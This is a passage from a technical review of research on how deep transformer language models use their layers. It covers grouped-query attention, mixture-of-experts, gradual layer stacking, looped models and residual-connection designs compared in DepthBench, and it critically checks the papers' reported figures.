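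The different numbers of steps also make the variances hard to compare, because a model's weights and variance usually grow during training. The paper's main graph aligns all the variance curves with the shortest run. If that means cutting the others off at 2,400 steps, the graph compares an 8,192-token model at the end of its learning-rate schedule with a 256-token model still close to its peak learning rate.

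Fewer steps can't easily explain the improvement up to 2,048 tokens, though, because the number of effective layers rose while the number of steps fell. A separate comparison of 1,024 and 4,096 tokens covered 16- and 32-layer models at thresholds of 5%, 10% and 20%. In all six cases, the model trained on longer texts had one to four more effective layers. Longer texts probably raise the count, even if not for the reason the theory gives.

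A small test of scaled initialisation casts further doubt on variance as the cause. At 1,024 tokens, scaled initialisation reduced the last layer's variance from about 3,000 to 2,000, but the usefulness score stayed at 0.81. At 4,096 tokens, the variance with scaled initialisation was about 500 and all 16 layers passed, compared with 13 under ordinary initialisation. This apparent gain at only the longer length is either noise or an interaction that the theory doesn't cover.

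### Sharing keys and values

An attention head computes a query, a key and a value vector for each token. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and the earlier ones to set the attention weights, then mixes the values using those weights. Models that generate text have to keep all the keys and values in memory. Grouped-query attention saves memory by letting several heads share one set of keys and values. With 16 heads, a group size of 4 leaves four sets and a group size of 16 leaves one.

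Sharing values between heads is sparsity only in a loose sense, because it doesn't cut any connection between tokens. Muhtar and colleagues argue that averaging the outputs of G independent heads divides their variance by G. But their calculation also assumes that each head attends equally to all tokens, so heads with the same values would produce identical outputs, and averaging them would not reduce the variance. In the experiment, a group size of 16 roughly halved the last layer's variance, a much smaller reduction than the calculation predicts.

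| Group size | Parameters | Training tokens | Perplexity | Causal score | Permutation score | Usefulness score | Effective layers (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no sharing) | 1.18B | 5.0B | 14.52 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 13 |
| 4 | 1.08B | 5.35B | 14.50 | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.87 | 14 |
| 16 | 1.05B | 5.6B | 14.47 | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 14 |

Sharing adds one effective layer. The permutation score rises at each step, which supports the idea that the layers become less interchangeable. But perplexity improves by only 0.05, and extra training text could account for that. The comparison holds computation constant and sharing makes the model smaller, so the model with a group size of 16 trained on 12% more tokens.

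### Mixture-of-experts

A mixture-of-experts model replaces each MLP with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token:

```
output = Σ g(i) · Expert_i(x),   summed over the k selected experts
```

The router also sets the weights g(i). The model can store many parameters but use only a fraction of them for any one token, called the active parameters. If the k selected experts have equal weights and independent outputs, their average has 1/k of the variance of a single expert's output.

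Muhtar and colleagues compared two such models with dense ones, which use all their parameters for every token. The smaller model routes each token to 4 of 32 experts, plus one that is always active, and the larger routes each token to 8 of 64.

| Model | Perplexity | Causal score | Permutation score | Usefulness score | Effective layers (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 400M | 17.56 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 14 |
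| Experts, 400M active of 2B | 15.89 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.94 | 15 |
| Dense, 1B | 14.52 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 13 |
| Experts, 1B active of 7B | 13.82 | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 15 |

The gain is one effective layer at the smaller size and two at the larger, and the other scores rise at both sizes. This is the strongest result among the four mechanisms. Muhtar and colleagues say in the paper and on their project page that the expert models beat the dense ones by more than 2 points of perplexity, but the actual differences are 1.67 and 0.70.

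It is less clear that the gain comes from lower variance. The last layer's variance fell to about a sixth in the smaller model and a third in the larger one, but under the 1/k rule, choosing eight experts should have reduced it more than choosing four. The larger expert model also trained at a learning rate of 0.0004 instead of 0.001. By the same paper's η/λ estimate, a lower rate reduces variance by itself. The smaller pair shares a learning rate, but its expert model has a residual stream half as wide as the dense model's.

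Expert models with the same number of active parameters also have several times as many parameters in total. Each of their layers can store more, so we would expect each layer to contribute more. Routing may also help a layer pass the usefulness test, because it sends different tokens through different experts, and the test's single matrix has to imitate all of them.

With the expert width of 2,048 listed in the appendix, the larger expert model would have about 13 billion parameters, 2 billion of them active. Either the width or the 7 billion label is wrong. If the width is right, the active parameters weren't equal either.

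### The combined recipe

Muhtar and colleagues then started from their 16- and 32-layer models, each with about 1.2 billion parameters, and combined the mechanisms by adding them one at a time to the 32-layer model. Accuracy is the average score on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag.

| Model | Usefulness score | Effective layers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers | 0.75 | 12 | 39.5% |
| 32 layers | 0.53 | 17 | 39.0% |
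| + texts of 4,096 tokens | 0.59 | 19 | 40.0% |
| + weight decay of 0.3 | 0.63 | 20 | 41.4% |
| + grouped-query attention and experts | 0.75 | 24 | 44.1% |

The final model has seven more effective layers than the plain 32-layer one. The abstract reports a 4.6-point improvement over the 16-layer model; the improvement over the plain 32-layer model is 5.1 points. As in the separate experiments, longer texts and stronger weight decay helped only up to a point. Texts of 8,192 tokens brought diminishing returns, and a weight decay of 1.0 lowered both accuracy and usefulness.

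According to the paper, all these models have the same training data and the same "parameter budgets". The appendix lists 10 billion training tokens for each, but the parameters are equal only if one counts the active ones. The last model has 32 layers with 64 experts each, a stream width of 1,120 and an expert width of 1,120. Each expert has three weight matrices, so

```
one expert         = 3 · 1,120 · 1,120        ≈ 3.8 million parameters
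all experts        = 32 · 64 · 3.8 million    ≈ 7.7 billion
experts in use     = 32 · 8 · 3.8 million     ≈ 1.0 billion
```

Attention and the token vectors add about 0.2 billion parameters, for a total of 7.9 billion, of which 1.2 billion are active. The recipe holds training tokens and active parameters fixed while total parameters rise more than sixfold. That rise comes in the last step, which also adds 2.7 of the 5.1 points of accuracy gained and four of the seven effective layers gained. The earlier steps add the other 2.4 points and three effective layers without changing the number of parameters.

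Muhtar and colleagues show that the recipe improves a 32-layer model. They present it as a way to make greater depth useful, but they don't report a 16-layer model with the same additions, which might have gained just as much. Their results therefore don't establish that 32 layers are better than 16 when both models use the recipe. Their separate 16-layer expert model, trained on half as much text, already had 15 effective layers (94%), compared with 24 (75%) for the 32-layer model with the recipe. Even with experts, then, the deeper model had more effective layers, but they made up a smaller share of its total.

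### Training duration

The 1.2-billion-parameter models in the separate tests trained on only about four tokens per parameter, and no study has isolated how longer training affects the number of effective layers. That would require training the same model for several lengths of time, each with a complete learning-rate schedule, and counting effective layers at the end of each run.

*Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026) identifies this as an open question for recursive models, which pass the residual stream through the same layers several times. In its two models, the separate passes contributed almost nothing, but both models had trained so little that the result might have changed with more training.

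The closest evidence comes from checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. In *Persistent Depth Ordering amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining*, Tao, Cheng and Xie (2026) skipped one layer at a time at five checkpoints from each of five models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. They skipped every layer except the first and last, and measured how often this changed the model's most likely next token. They tested three of the models on general, mathematical and code texts and the other two on general text only, giving 11 combinations of model and text.

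The average effect of skipping a layer grew by 2 to 9 percentage points in eight combinations and shrank by 1.5 to 2.5 points in the other three, all from OLMo-2 7B. Longer training therefore doesn't always make a model depend more on its individual layers. The ranking of layers was more stable than the size of their effects. The median correlation between rankings was 0.91 for neighbouring checkpoints and 0.68 for the first and last.

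In nine of the 11 combinations, the largest share of the change was in the first third of the layers. Late layers don't seem to catch up much as training continues, at least over the period Tao and colleagues observed. But their first OLMo-2 7B checkpoint had already seen 391 billion tokens, or about 56 per parameter, so the study can't show what more training would have done for models that stopped at four per parameter.

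Tao and colleagues also studied why the effect grows, using six training runs of the small Pythia-160M. Skipping a layer changed the top prediction 29% of the time early in training and 37% at the end. Over the same period, the average update grew from 0.39 to 0.59 of the stream's size. When they compared disturbances of equal relative size, the output changed slightly less on average at the end of training than earlier, although it changed more in response to the smallest disturbances. The layers seem to have become more important mainly because their updates grew relative to the stream, rather than because the rest of the model became more sensitive to them.

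Layers also become more specialised during training. Garcia took checkpoints of Pythia 410M and 1.4B and compared the effects of swapping two neighbouring layers and of overwriting one with a copy of the other. In untrained models, overwriting did barely more damage than swapping, with an average difference of about 0.03 in KL divergence. By the end of training, the average difference was 0.26 in the smaller model and 0.40 in the larger one, so a layer's neighbour had become a worse substitute for it. The growth was uneven. In the larger model, the median difference was only 0.07 and the largest was 2.36.

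Attention sublayers may be an exception. *What Matters in Transformers?* (2024), an earlier version of the work by He and colleagues, reports that deleting half the attention sublayers of Llama 2 70B lowered performance by only 2.4%, and that such redundancy was present throughout training. He and colleagues later found the same redundancy in models with random weights. If that finding holds, training doesn't create the redundancy, and further training may not remove it.

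Two other studies varied the amount of training text, but neither counted effective layers. *Layerwise Importance Analysis of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) extended the training of 12- and 40-layer models well beyond 20 tokens per parameter to check its conclusions about where in the stack MLPs matter most. *Rethinking the Value of Transformer Components* (2020) found that English–French translation models had fewer unimportant components when trained on a larger dataset. A larger dataset also has more varied text, and the same study concluded that insufficient training was not the reason components were unimportant.

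## Adding layers during training

Nearly all the models in the earlier experiments had their full number of layers from the first training step. Gradual stacking instead starts training with only a few layers. The developers then copy a block of them, insert the copy and continue training the deeper model, repeating this until it reaches its final depth. Researchers first used the method to save computation, because a training step takes less while the model is shallow. Kapl and colleagues found that the finished models also depend more on their later layers than ordinary models of the same size do.

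A copied layer starts with the same weights as the original, but the two then train separately. The finished model therefore has the same structure as one trained at full depth, with no shared weights.

### Choosing what to copy

An older version of gradual stacking copies the last layers and puts the copies on top. In *On the Inductive Bias of Stacking Towards Improving Reasoning*, Saunshi, Miryoosefi and colleagues (2024) object that this leaves the original last layers in the wrong place, because last layers have a special role in producing the prediction. Continued training doesn't fix this, since the weights of copied blocks were still very similar at the end. In ALBERT, a model that uses the same weights in every layer, they found that the middle layers activated the most similar sets of MLP neurons, while the first and last layers behaved differently. They therefore proposed copying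 the middle block instead, a method they call MIDAS.

LIDAS, which Kapl and colleagues introduced, copies the middle layers even if they belong to two different blocks. Take a model with layers 0 to 7 and blocks of four:

```
before         0 1 2 3 | 4 5 6 7
after MIDAS    0 1 2 3 | 0 1 2 3 | 4 5 6 7
after LIDAS    0 1 2 3 4 5 | 2 3 4 5 | 6 7
```

With two blocks, neither is exactly in the middle, so MIDAS copies the lower one. The two methods copy the same layers when the number of blocks is odd. Growing a model from 4 to 24 layers takes five steps, and the methods differ in only two of them.

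Under both methods, every fourth layer of the finished model derives from the same original layer. In the example, layers 4 to 7 began as copies of layers 0 to 3, so both 12-layer models consist of three groups of layers, each derived from the same four original layers in the same order. Later growth steps preserve this pattern.

Copying layers can disrupt the model at first, but the loss at that point is a poor guide to the loss later in training. In *Landscape-Aware Growing*, Karp, Saunshi and colleagues (2024) tried 30 ways of extending a 12-layer BERT model to 16 layers. The correlation with the loss 100,000 steps after the extension was −0.51 for the loss immediately after it and 0.98 for the loss 5,000 steps after it. The choice of layers therefore matters mainly because it affects what the model can learn soon after the extension.

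### What growing saves

Kapl and colleagues made the length of each stage proportional to the model's depth during that stage. With k stages and T steps in total,

```
steps in stage i = T · i / (1 + 2 + … + k)
```

The 1.7-billion-parameter model grew from 4 to 24 layers in six stages over 170,000 steps. It then trained at full depth for another 30,000 steps while the learning rate fell. The first stage lasted about 8,100 steps and the sixth about 48,600. The model averaged 18.3 layers over all 200,000 steps, or 76% of its final depth.

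Kapl and colleagues calculate that growing the model took 78% as much computation as training it at full depth throughout. This is slightly above 76% because some of the computation, such as the output step, doesn't depend on the number of layers. The 1.29-fold speed-up they report compares computation, not measured running time.

Developers can also use the saved computation to train on more text. *UpLoop* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a LIDAS model with an ordinary one, both with 370 million parameters and trained with the same amount of computation. The LIDAS model was trained on 20% more tokens and had a loss of 2.75, against 2.78 for the ordinary model.

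### What the grown models do better

Saunshi and colleagues had already found that MIDAS improved some abilities without improving the loss. In their largest models, with 8 billion parameters and 72 layers, the loss was 1.844 with MIDAS and 1.841 without, but accuracy on maths word problems rose from 34.9% to 43.1%, with a calculator doing the arithmetic. The gain depended on which layers were copied. At 2 billion parameters, copying the middle layers raised the score from 27.1% to 38.2%, while copying the last layers lowered it to 24.5%.

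Kapl and colleagues tested both middle-copying methods in the same experiment as LayerNorm Scaling, which used SmolLM models of two sizes:

| Measure | 360M, full depth | 360M, MIDAS | 360M, LIDAS | 1.7B, full depth | 1.7B, MIDAS | 1.7B, LIDAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on unseen text | 2.18 | 2.18 | 2.16 | 1.96 | 1.97 | 1.96 |
| Factual questions (score out of 100) | 14.50 | 13.75 | 14.57 | 18.61 | 18.50 | 19.08 |
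| Reasoning primitives | 30.06% | 28.18% | 31.20% | 34.84% | 40.88% | 47.34% |
| Maths word problems | 3.69% | 4.39% | 4.36% | 13.75% | 16.07% | 18.59% |
| Word problems after further maths training | 8.10% | 13.43% | 12.30% | 23.28% | 24.01% | 24.60% |

The grown models do better than ordinary models on reasoning primitives and word problems. Their loss and factual scores are about the same as the ordinary models', so the advantage doesn't come simply from better text prediction or more factual knowledge. At 1.7 billion parameters, further training on mathematical text reduced LIDAS's lead on word problems from 4.84 points to 1.32 and MIDAS's from 2.32 to 0.73, so ordinary models can apparently make up much of the difference with such training.

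At 360 million parameters, the lead grew after the maths training, but its size is uncertain because it differed in a second run with another random seed. In that run, MIDAS scored 8.50% and the full-depth model 7.91%, a difference of 0.59 points, compared with 5.33 in the first run. LIDAS scored 10.47%. Kapl and colleagues write that the ranking of the methods was the same with both seeds. However, before the maths training in the second run, LIDAS had the lowest word-problem score of the three, at 2.59%. The researchers trained the larger models with only one seed.

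More than four fifths of LIDAS's initial gain at 1.7 billion parameters came from two of the six sets of word problems: addition and subtraction, where the score rose from 14.7% to 25.7%, and problems with a single operation, where it rose from 25.2% to 38.4%. On problems with several operations, the score rose only from 1.2% to 2.9%. These results give little evidence that growing the model enabled it to work through longer chains of steps.

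A follow-up study, *From Growing to Looping* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2026), used better mathematical text for a fifth of the last 30,000 training steps. LIDAS then scored 35.5% on word problems and 13.3% on the harder GSM8K, compared with 33.0% and 10.6% for the full-depth model. LIDAS thus kept its lead with better maths data, although these results also come from one run per method.

### Later layers matter more

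Kapl and colleagues used several tests to find out where the 1.7-billion-parameter models do their work. Each addresses a different sense of contribution.

The depth score, which measures influence on later tokens, was higher for both grown models than for the full-depth model, most clearly on maths problems. A higher score could result from early layers mattering less, even if later ones matter no more.

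The tuned lens shows how the current prediction develops across layers. When the task was to recall a variable's value, the full-depth model came close to its final accuracy by layer 18 of 24, whereas the grown models' accuracy kept rising up to the last layer. On GSM8K, the grown models' five most likely tokens at late layers also overlapped less with their final five than the full-depth model's did.

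The tuned lens can miss an answer that is already present in a form no linear map can decode. Skipping layers avoids this problem. When Kapl and colleagues skipped late layers, accuracy fell substantially more in the grown models. That test combines all three senses of contribution. Together with the depth score and the lens, it is good evidence that growing models of this size increases their use of later layers.

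The results for the 360-million-parameter models are less clear. On MATH, the grown models had higher depth scores than the full-depth model, but by a smaller margin. On MQuAKE's multi-hop questions, only MIDAS had a higher depth score.

Growing also leaves a repeating pattern. In the middle of the grown models, the attention sublayer's output increases relative to the residual stream from each block's first layer to its last, then drops at the start of the next block. Skipping a block's second layer affects its third especially strongly. When processing later tokens, the third layer directly uses the outputs of almost all the layers below it. Kapl and colleagues suggest that the second layer prepares information and the third gathers it.

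In models trained with blocks of three and eight layers, the cycles again followed the block boundaries. The pattern therefore comes from how the model grew and isn't specific to blocks of four.

It is less clear why the later layers gain influence. In the follow-up study, the residual stream grew more slowly in the LIDAS model than in the full-depth one, which should dilute late updates less. But LayerNorm Scaling also slowed this growth and moved computation to earlier layers, so slower growth can't be the whole explanation. The order of training may also contribute. The top four layers of a MIDAS model have been at the top since it had eight layers, when fewer updates had accumulated below them. They may have learned to make large contributions then and kept doing so, although no experiment has isolated this effect.

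### Swapping blocks and reversing layers

If later layers are more indispensable in grown models, those models might also be more sensitive to layer order. Kapl and colleagues tested this by swapping neighbouring groups of one, two, four or eight layers, keeping the order within each group. They measured accuracy on the variable task and on LAMBADA, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage.

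Swapping single layers did little harm to any of the models, except near the input. The full-depth model deteriorated quickly as the swapped groups got larger, while the grown models lost relatively little accuracy for groups of up to four layers. With groups of eight swapped in the middle, the full-depth model's accuracy fell to chance, but the grown models stayed above it.

Reversing four consecutive layers, by contrast, damaged the grown models more than swaps did, while the full-depth model tolerated reversals among its later layers fairly well. MIDAS performed worst when the reversal covered the last two layers of one block and the first two of the next.

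The number of reordered pairs can't explain this, because swapping two groups of four layers changes the relative order of 16 pairs (each layer in one group with each in the other), while reversing four layers changes only six. But the reversal disrupts every connection between neighbours in the group, whereas the swap leaves both groups intact. The grown models seem to depend more on short sequences of layers than on the order of those sequences.

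A likely reason is that the layers share ancestors. Swapping two adjacent groups of four moves each of their layers by four places, so each position receives a layer descended from the same original as the one it replaces. If layers with the same ancestor do similar work, the model still performs roughly the same operations in the same order. This doesn't explain everything, because the grown models also tolerated swaps of groups of two better than the full-depth model did, and those swaps move layers by only two places, so the ancestors no longer match.

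### Why swaps are ambiguous

Different models can react to a swap in the same way, as an invented example shows. Each model in the example has four layers and a residual stream of one number, which starts at 1.

- In the idle model, every layer adds 0.
- In the independent model, every layer adds 2.25.
- In the repeating model, layers 0 and 2 add 1, while layers 1 and 3 add whatever number is already in the stream, which doubles it.

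| Final value of the stream | Idle | Independent | Repeating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal order | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| First two layers swapped with last two | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| All four layers reversed | 1 | 10 | 7 |
| Last two layers deleted | 1 | 5.5 | 4 |

Swapping the two halves changes nothing in any of the models, so only the other two tests can distinguish them. The idle model needs none of its layers, the independent model needs all of them but in any order, and the repeating model needs each pair in the right order.

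The permutation score has the same weakness. Swapping layers 0 and 2 of the repeating model has no effect, and neither does swapping layers 1 and 3, because the layers in each pair do the same thing. A low score may therefore mean that layers are idle, that they average out one another's errors, or that they repeat the same useful step.

The damage from skipping and reversing layers suggests that layers in the grown models perform repeated, self-contained steps rather than being idle. Liang and colleagues provide more direct evidence from a model grown from 4 to 16 layers. Pairs of layers copied from the same source in the last growth step began with identical weights. At the end of training, their weights had an average cosine similarity of 0.383, compared with 0.024 for other pairs.

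Liang and colleagues tested whether layers descended from the same original layer still did similar work. They replaced one layer's update with the update another layer would make from the same input, adjusted to the same length. Replacing an attention update raised the loss by 0.029 if the two layers shared an original layer and by 0.099 if they didn't. For MLP updates, the increases were 0.055 and 0.098. The copies were therefore imperfect substitutes for one another, but they still functioned similarly. Training had also included running the model's middle four layers twice, which may have affected how similar the layers remained.

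In their follow-up, Kapl and colleagues ran four middle layers an extra time without retraining. If those layers were idle, repeating them should make little difference. In the grown models, repeating them as much as doubled accuracy on a task that involved continuing a copied list of words, while the full-depth model rarely benefited. Most of the gain came from the first extra run, and more than two extra runs often made the results worse. The effect was smaller on some other tasks, but it suggests that a block of layers can usefully process its own output.

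### Looped models

Looped models make this repetition explicit by applying the same layers several times. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) reports that, like MIDAS models, they do better on reasoning tasks than their loss would predict, but it does not establish why.

Kapl and colleagues' follow-up compared the full-depth and LIDAS models with two looped models of the same width. One applied four layers six times. The other applied its first four layers once, its middle four layers four times, and its last four layers once. Each token passed through 24 layers in every model. Both looped models had higher depth scores than the full-depth model, continued to improve their predictions in later layers, and had the same four-layer cycles as LIDAS.

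Swapping single layers in the middle harmed the fully looped model much more than the full-depth or LIDAS model, but giving the looped model separate first and last layers restored its tolerance. Swapping two neighbouring groups of four layers would have no effect on the fully looped model, because its sequence repeats every four layers and each position would keep the same weights. The model's apparent sensitivity to layer order therefore depends on the size of the swap.

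Looping also shows that using later layers more doesn't guarantee a better model. The looped version with separate first and last layers scored 39.9% on the reasoning primitives, compared with 34.6% for the full-depth model. But its loss was higher (2.05 against 1.96), and it solved 6.9% of the word problems, compared with 13.6%. It had half as many distinct layers, so looping itself may not have caused the weaker results.

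How much a model gains from repeated layers also depends on its residual connections. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepLoop*, trained models with 24 distinct layers that ran the whole stack one, three, five or seven times. Because all the runs share weights, one training step changes every run at once, and the effects can add up. DeepLoop limits this by giving the incoming stream more weight than DeepNorm does:

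```
α = (2N)^(1/2)   instead of   (2N)^(1/4)
```

N counts every use of a layer, including repeats. The losses were as follows:

| Runs through the stack | Pre-LN | DeepLoop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.625 | 2.626 |
| 3 | 2.578 | 2.563 |
| 5 | 2.564 | 2.544 |
| 7 | 2.556 | 2.528 |

DeepLoop gained more from the extra runs, though about two thirds of its improvement came from the first two. Each result comes from one random seed, and the designs also differ in where they normalise the stream. The losses measure how much each added pair of runs helps the whole model, but not how much each layer contributes within a run.

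## Ten residual designs compared at a fixed parameter count

When researchers compare models of different depths, the deeper ones are usually larger too. In DepthBench, Wang and colleagues instead kept every model at about 400 million parameters by making the deeper ones narrower. They compared ten designs that differ in how they normalise the residual stream or in how layers pass results to one another. Standard Pre-LN models got slightly worse with depth, while models with hyper-connections or attention residuals, two newer replacements for the residual stream, got better.

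### Trading width for depth

A model with L layers, width d and a vocabulary of V tokens has roughly this many parameters:

```
parameters ≈ 12 · L · d² + 2 · V · d
```

The layers hold 12Ld² parameters, and the tables that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into token scores hold the other 2Vd. Going from 16 layers to 32 at a width of 1,216 would raise the total from about 406 million to 690 million, so a lower loss might just reflect the larger model. Reducing the width compensates for the added layers. Halving it leaves each layer with a quarter of the parameters, which makes room for four times as many layers.

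| Layers | Width | Aspect ratio | Parameters in the layers | All parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,216 | 76 | 284M | 407M |
| 20 | 1,120 | 56 | 301M | 414M |
| 24 | 1,024 | 43 | 302M | 405M |
| 28 | 960 | 34 | 310M | 406M |
| 32 | 896 | 28 | 309M | 399M |
| 42 | 800 | 19 | 324M | 404M |
| 70 | 640 | 9 | 345M | 409M |

Narrower models have smaller token tables, so their layers hold a larger share of the fixed parameter total. Wang and colleagues therefore trained another series of models, each with about 300 million parameters in its layers, ranging from 16 layers of width 1,248 to 84 layers of width 544. The deeper models in this series are smaller overall.

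The 400-million-parameter models were trained on 8 billion tokens, with a learning rate chosen for each design. LayerNorm Scaling worked best at 0.01, five times the best rate for Pre-LN. Even at that rate it gained little from depth, so a poorly chosen learning rate doesn't explain its weak result here.

Five of the ten designs differ in their normalisation: Pre-LN, LayerNorm Scaling, DeepNorm, KEEL and Sandwich-LN, which normalises each sublayer's output as well as its input. The other five change how layers connect.

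### Hyper-connections

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Hyper-Connections*, replace the single residual stream with several, usually four, each as wide as the original. A sublayer F reads a weighted sum of the streams. The model then mixes the streams with one another and adds F's output to each:

```
input    = Σ a(i) · x(i)
x_new(j) = Σ M(i,j) · x(i) + b(j) · F( Norm(input) )
```

The sums run over all streams i. The model learns the reading weights a, the mixing weights M and the writing weights b, and can adjust them for each token.

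Suppose there are two streams, holding the numbers 4 and 2, and no normalisation. With reading weights of 0.5 and 0.5, the sublayer receives 3. Suppose it outputs 1, which is added only to stream 1. If stream 1 otherwise keeps its content, its new value is 4 + 1 = 5. If stream 2 becomes the average of the two old values, its new value is 3.

At the start of training, a model with hyper-connections (HC) computes the same thing as a Pre-LN model. All streams begin as copies of the token's vector, keep their content and receive every output in full, so they stay identical until training changes the weights.

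In a Pre-LN model, every layer receives the sum of the embedding and all earlier layers' outputs. Separate streams let the model learn which layers build on which. For example, if layer 5 writes only to stream 1, layer 6 works in sequence with it when it reads from stream 1, and in parallel when it reads only from stream 2.

Zhu and colleagues trained models with a billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. The loss was 2.811 with ordinary residual connections, 2.819 with one stream and learned weights, 2.802 with two streams, 2.781 with four and 2.778 with eight. Learned weights alone didn't help, and going from four streams to eight lowered the loss by only 0.003.

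HC can become unstable because mixing happens at every sublayer. If each step enlarges a signal by 13%, 64 steps enlarge it about 2,500-fold. In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) measured a gain of nearly 3,000 in a 27-billion-parameter model whose training loss jumped at around step 12,000.

The constrained version, mHC, requires the mixing weights in M to be non-negative and every row and column to sum to one. Mixing can then redistribute content between streams but can't amplify it. Suppose two streams hold 4 and 0, and at each step each keeps 75% of its own content and takes 25% of the other's. They become 3 and 1, then 2.5 and 1.5. The total stays at 4 while the difference halves at every step.

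In the 27-billion-parameter model, mHC reduced the maximum gain to about 1.6. The remaining amplification arises because the algorithm that enforces the constraint stops after 20 rounds of alternately rescaling columns and rows, so the constraint is met only approximately. Yang and Gao (2026) warn in *mHC-lite* that this error can accumulate with depth, and they construct matrices that satisfy the constraint exactly.

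The final loss was 0.021 lower with mHC than with ordinary residual connections. The GSM8K score was 46.7% with ordinary residual connections, 53.2% with HC and 53.8% with mHC. Xie and colleagues report that mHC adds 6.7% to training time.

### Attention residuals

Attention residuals (AttnRes) store the sublayers' outputs separately and let each sublayer choose how much of each to read. The Kimi Team (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, who work at the Chinese company Moonshot, define the input of sublayer l as

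```
input(l) = Σ w(i) · v(i),   summed over i = 0 … l−1
w        = softmax over i of  q(l) · Norm( v(i) )
```

Here v(0) is the token's initial vector, v(i) is the output of sublayer i (counting from 1), and q(l) is a learned vector for sublayer l. The weights w sum to one and vary between tokens because the outputs differ.

Suppose the initial vector is (1, 0) and the first two sublayers output (0, 4) and (2, 0). A Pre-LN model would pass on the sum of all three, (3, 4), in which the first sublayer's output is the largest part. With weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, AttnRes passes on (1.4, 0.8), in which the second sublayer's output is the largest part. The next sublayer can weight the same vectors differently. A late output can therefore have a large influence without having a large norm, however many outputs came before it.

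All the vectors q(l) start at zero, which gives every source the same weight. The resulting average points in the same direction as Pre-LN's sum, so this design also starts out equivalent to Pre-LN.

The version above is Full AttnRes. Storing and transferring every output takes a lot of memory and bandwidth in large models, so Block AttnRes divides the sublayers into about eight blocks and sums the outputs within each. A sublayer can select from the initial vector, the sums of the finished blocks and the running sum of its own block. If the first two sublayers in the example formed a block, the third could select their sum, (2, 4), but not either output alone.

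The Kimi Team tested several versions in a 16-layer mixture-of-experts model:

| Design | Loss |
|---|---|
| Pre-LN | 1.766 |
| Full AttnRes | 1.737 |
| Full AttnRes, same weights for every token | 1.749 |
| Only the initial vector and the eight latest outputs | 1.764 |
| Block AttnRes, four sublayers per block | 1.746 |
| mHC | 1.747 |

Letting layers read only recent outputs removed nearly all of the gain, so most of the gain depends on reading outputs from much lower in the model.

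The tenth design in DepthBench, mixture-of-depths attention (MoDA), keeps the ordinary residual stream but extends the attention sublayer. Each token attends to earlier tokens as usual, and also to the keys and values that lower layers computed for that same token. At 24 layers, MoDA had a loss of 2.764, within the range of the Pre-LN models, even though it had 12% more parameters. Its designers favour a Post-LN version, but that version did much worse in these tests, with a best loss of 2.912.

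### Losses from 16 to 70 layers

Wang and colleagues found these losses on unseen text at about 400 million parameters:

| Design | 16 layers | 32 layers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-LN | 2.759 | 2.782 | +0.023 |
| Full AttnRes | 2.751 | 2.718 | −0.033 |
| HC | 2.729 | 2.699 | −0.030 |

At 32 layers, HC's perplexity is 14.9 and Pre-LN's is 16.2. HC's loss is already 0.030 lower than Pre-LN's at 16 layers, so some of its advantage does not depend on great depth. Full AttnRes's loss is lower by only 0.008 at 16 layers and by 0.064 at 32.

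HC and Full AttnRes kept improving with depth up to 70 layers. They also did so when Wang and colleagues held the parameters in the layers constant, so the benefit doesn't come from moving parameters out of the token tables. Deeper versions of both also generally predicted text about maths, science and programming better.

Deeper models need more computation at the same parameter count. By the formula Wang and colleagues use, a 32-layer model needs about 7% more than a 16-layer one on training texts of 2,048 tokens, and a 70-layer model about 22% more. This can't explain the contrast between designs, because the deeper Pre-LN models also used more computation and still got worse.

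The other designs showed weak or uneven trends. Block AttnRes had its lowest loss, 2.715, at 20 layers, and its loss rose to 2.730 at 32 layers. The 20-layer models have about 4% more parameters than the 32-layer ones, which may account for a little of the difference. The lowest loss for Block AttnRes is slightly below the loss for Full AttnRes at 32 layers, so a model can gain from better connections without being especially deep. The best depth for mHC was 24 layers.

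To test whether the trends hold in larger models, Wang and colleagues trained Pre-LN, Full AttnRes and HC at 1.6 billion parameters with 28, 40 and 54 layers. Full AttnRes still improved with depth, but HC no longer showed a clear benefit. An HC model with 500 million parameters also failed during training when its gradients exploded. It had only 17 layers, the fewest of the three shapes at its size, so great depth wasn't the cause.

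Wang and colleagues think HC needs finer learning-rate tuning at larger sizes. They tuned the rates only at 400 million parameters and used a single rate for all the 1.6-billion-parameter models. It is therefore still unclear whether HC benefits from depth in larger models.

The Kimi Team's comparison of model shapes is less favourable to extreme depth. They held training computation constant and varied the aspect ratio and the number of attention heads. The best aspect ratio was about 60 for Pre-LN and 45 for AttnRes, so AttnRes favoured deeper models. But with the best ratio of heads to layers, AttnRes's loss rose from 1.802 at an aspect ratio of 45 to 1.816 at 30 and 1.877 at 15. In DepthBench, by contrast, Full AttnRes was still improving at an aspect ratio of 9.

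The Kimi Team used mixture-of-experts models and fixed the number of active parameters, while Wang and colleagues used dense models and fixed the total number. The Kimi Team also label the design in their comparison only as "attention residuals", which doesn't specify the version. If they used the block version, the results would largely agree, because Block AttnRes also did best at an intermediate depth in DepthBench.

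### Whether late layers do more

A lower loss in deeper models doesn't show which layers are responsible. Wang and colleagues therefore counted the strong causal effects and damaging swaps among layers in the last three quarters of each model. In a 32-layer model, this covers 276 pairs:

| Design | Causal score above 0.45 | Permutation score above 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-LN | about 1% | about 8% |
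| HC | about 7% | about 35% |
| Full AttnRes | about 16% | about 46% |

Only about three pairs in the Pre-LN model pass the causal test, compared with 19 for HC and 44 for Full AttnRes. For a model with a loss of 2.7, passing the permutation test means that a swap raises the loss above 3.1. DeepNorm and KEEL scored no higher than the other normalisation designs, although they build on Post-LN and might therefore have had strong late layers.

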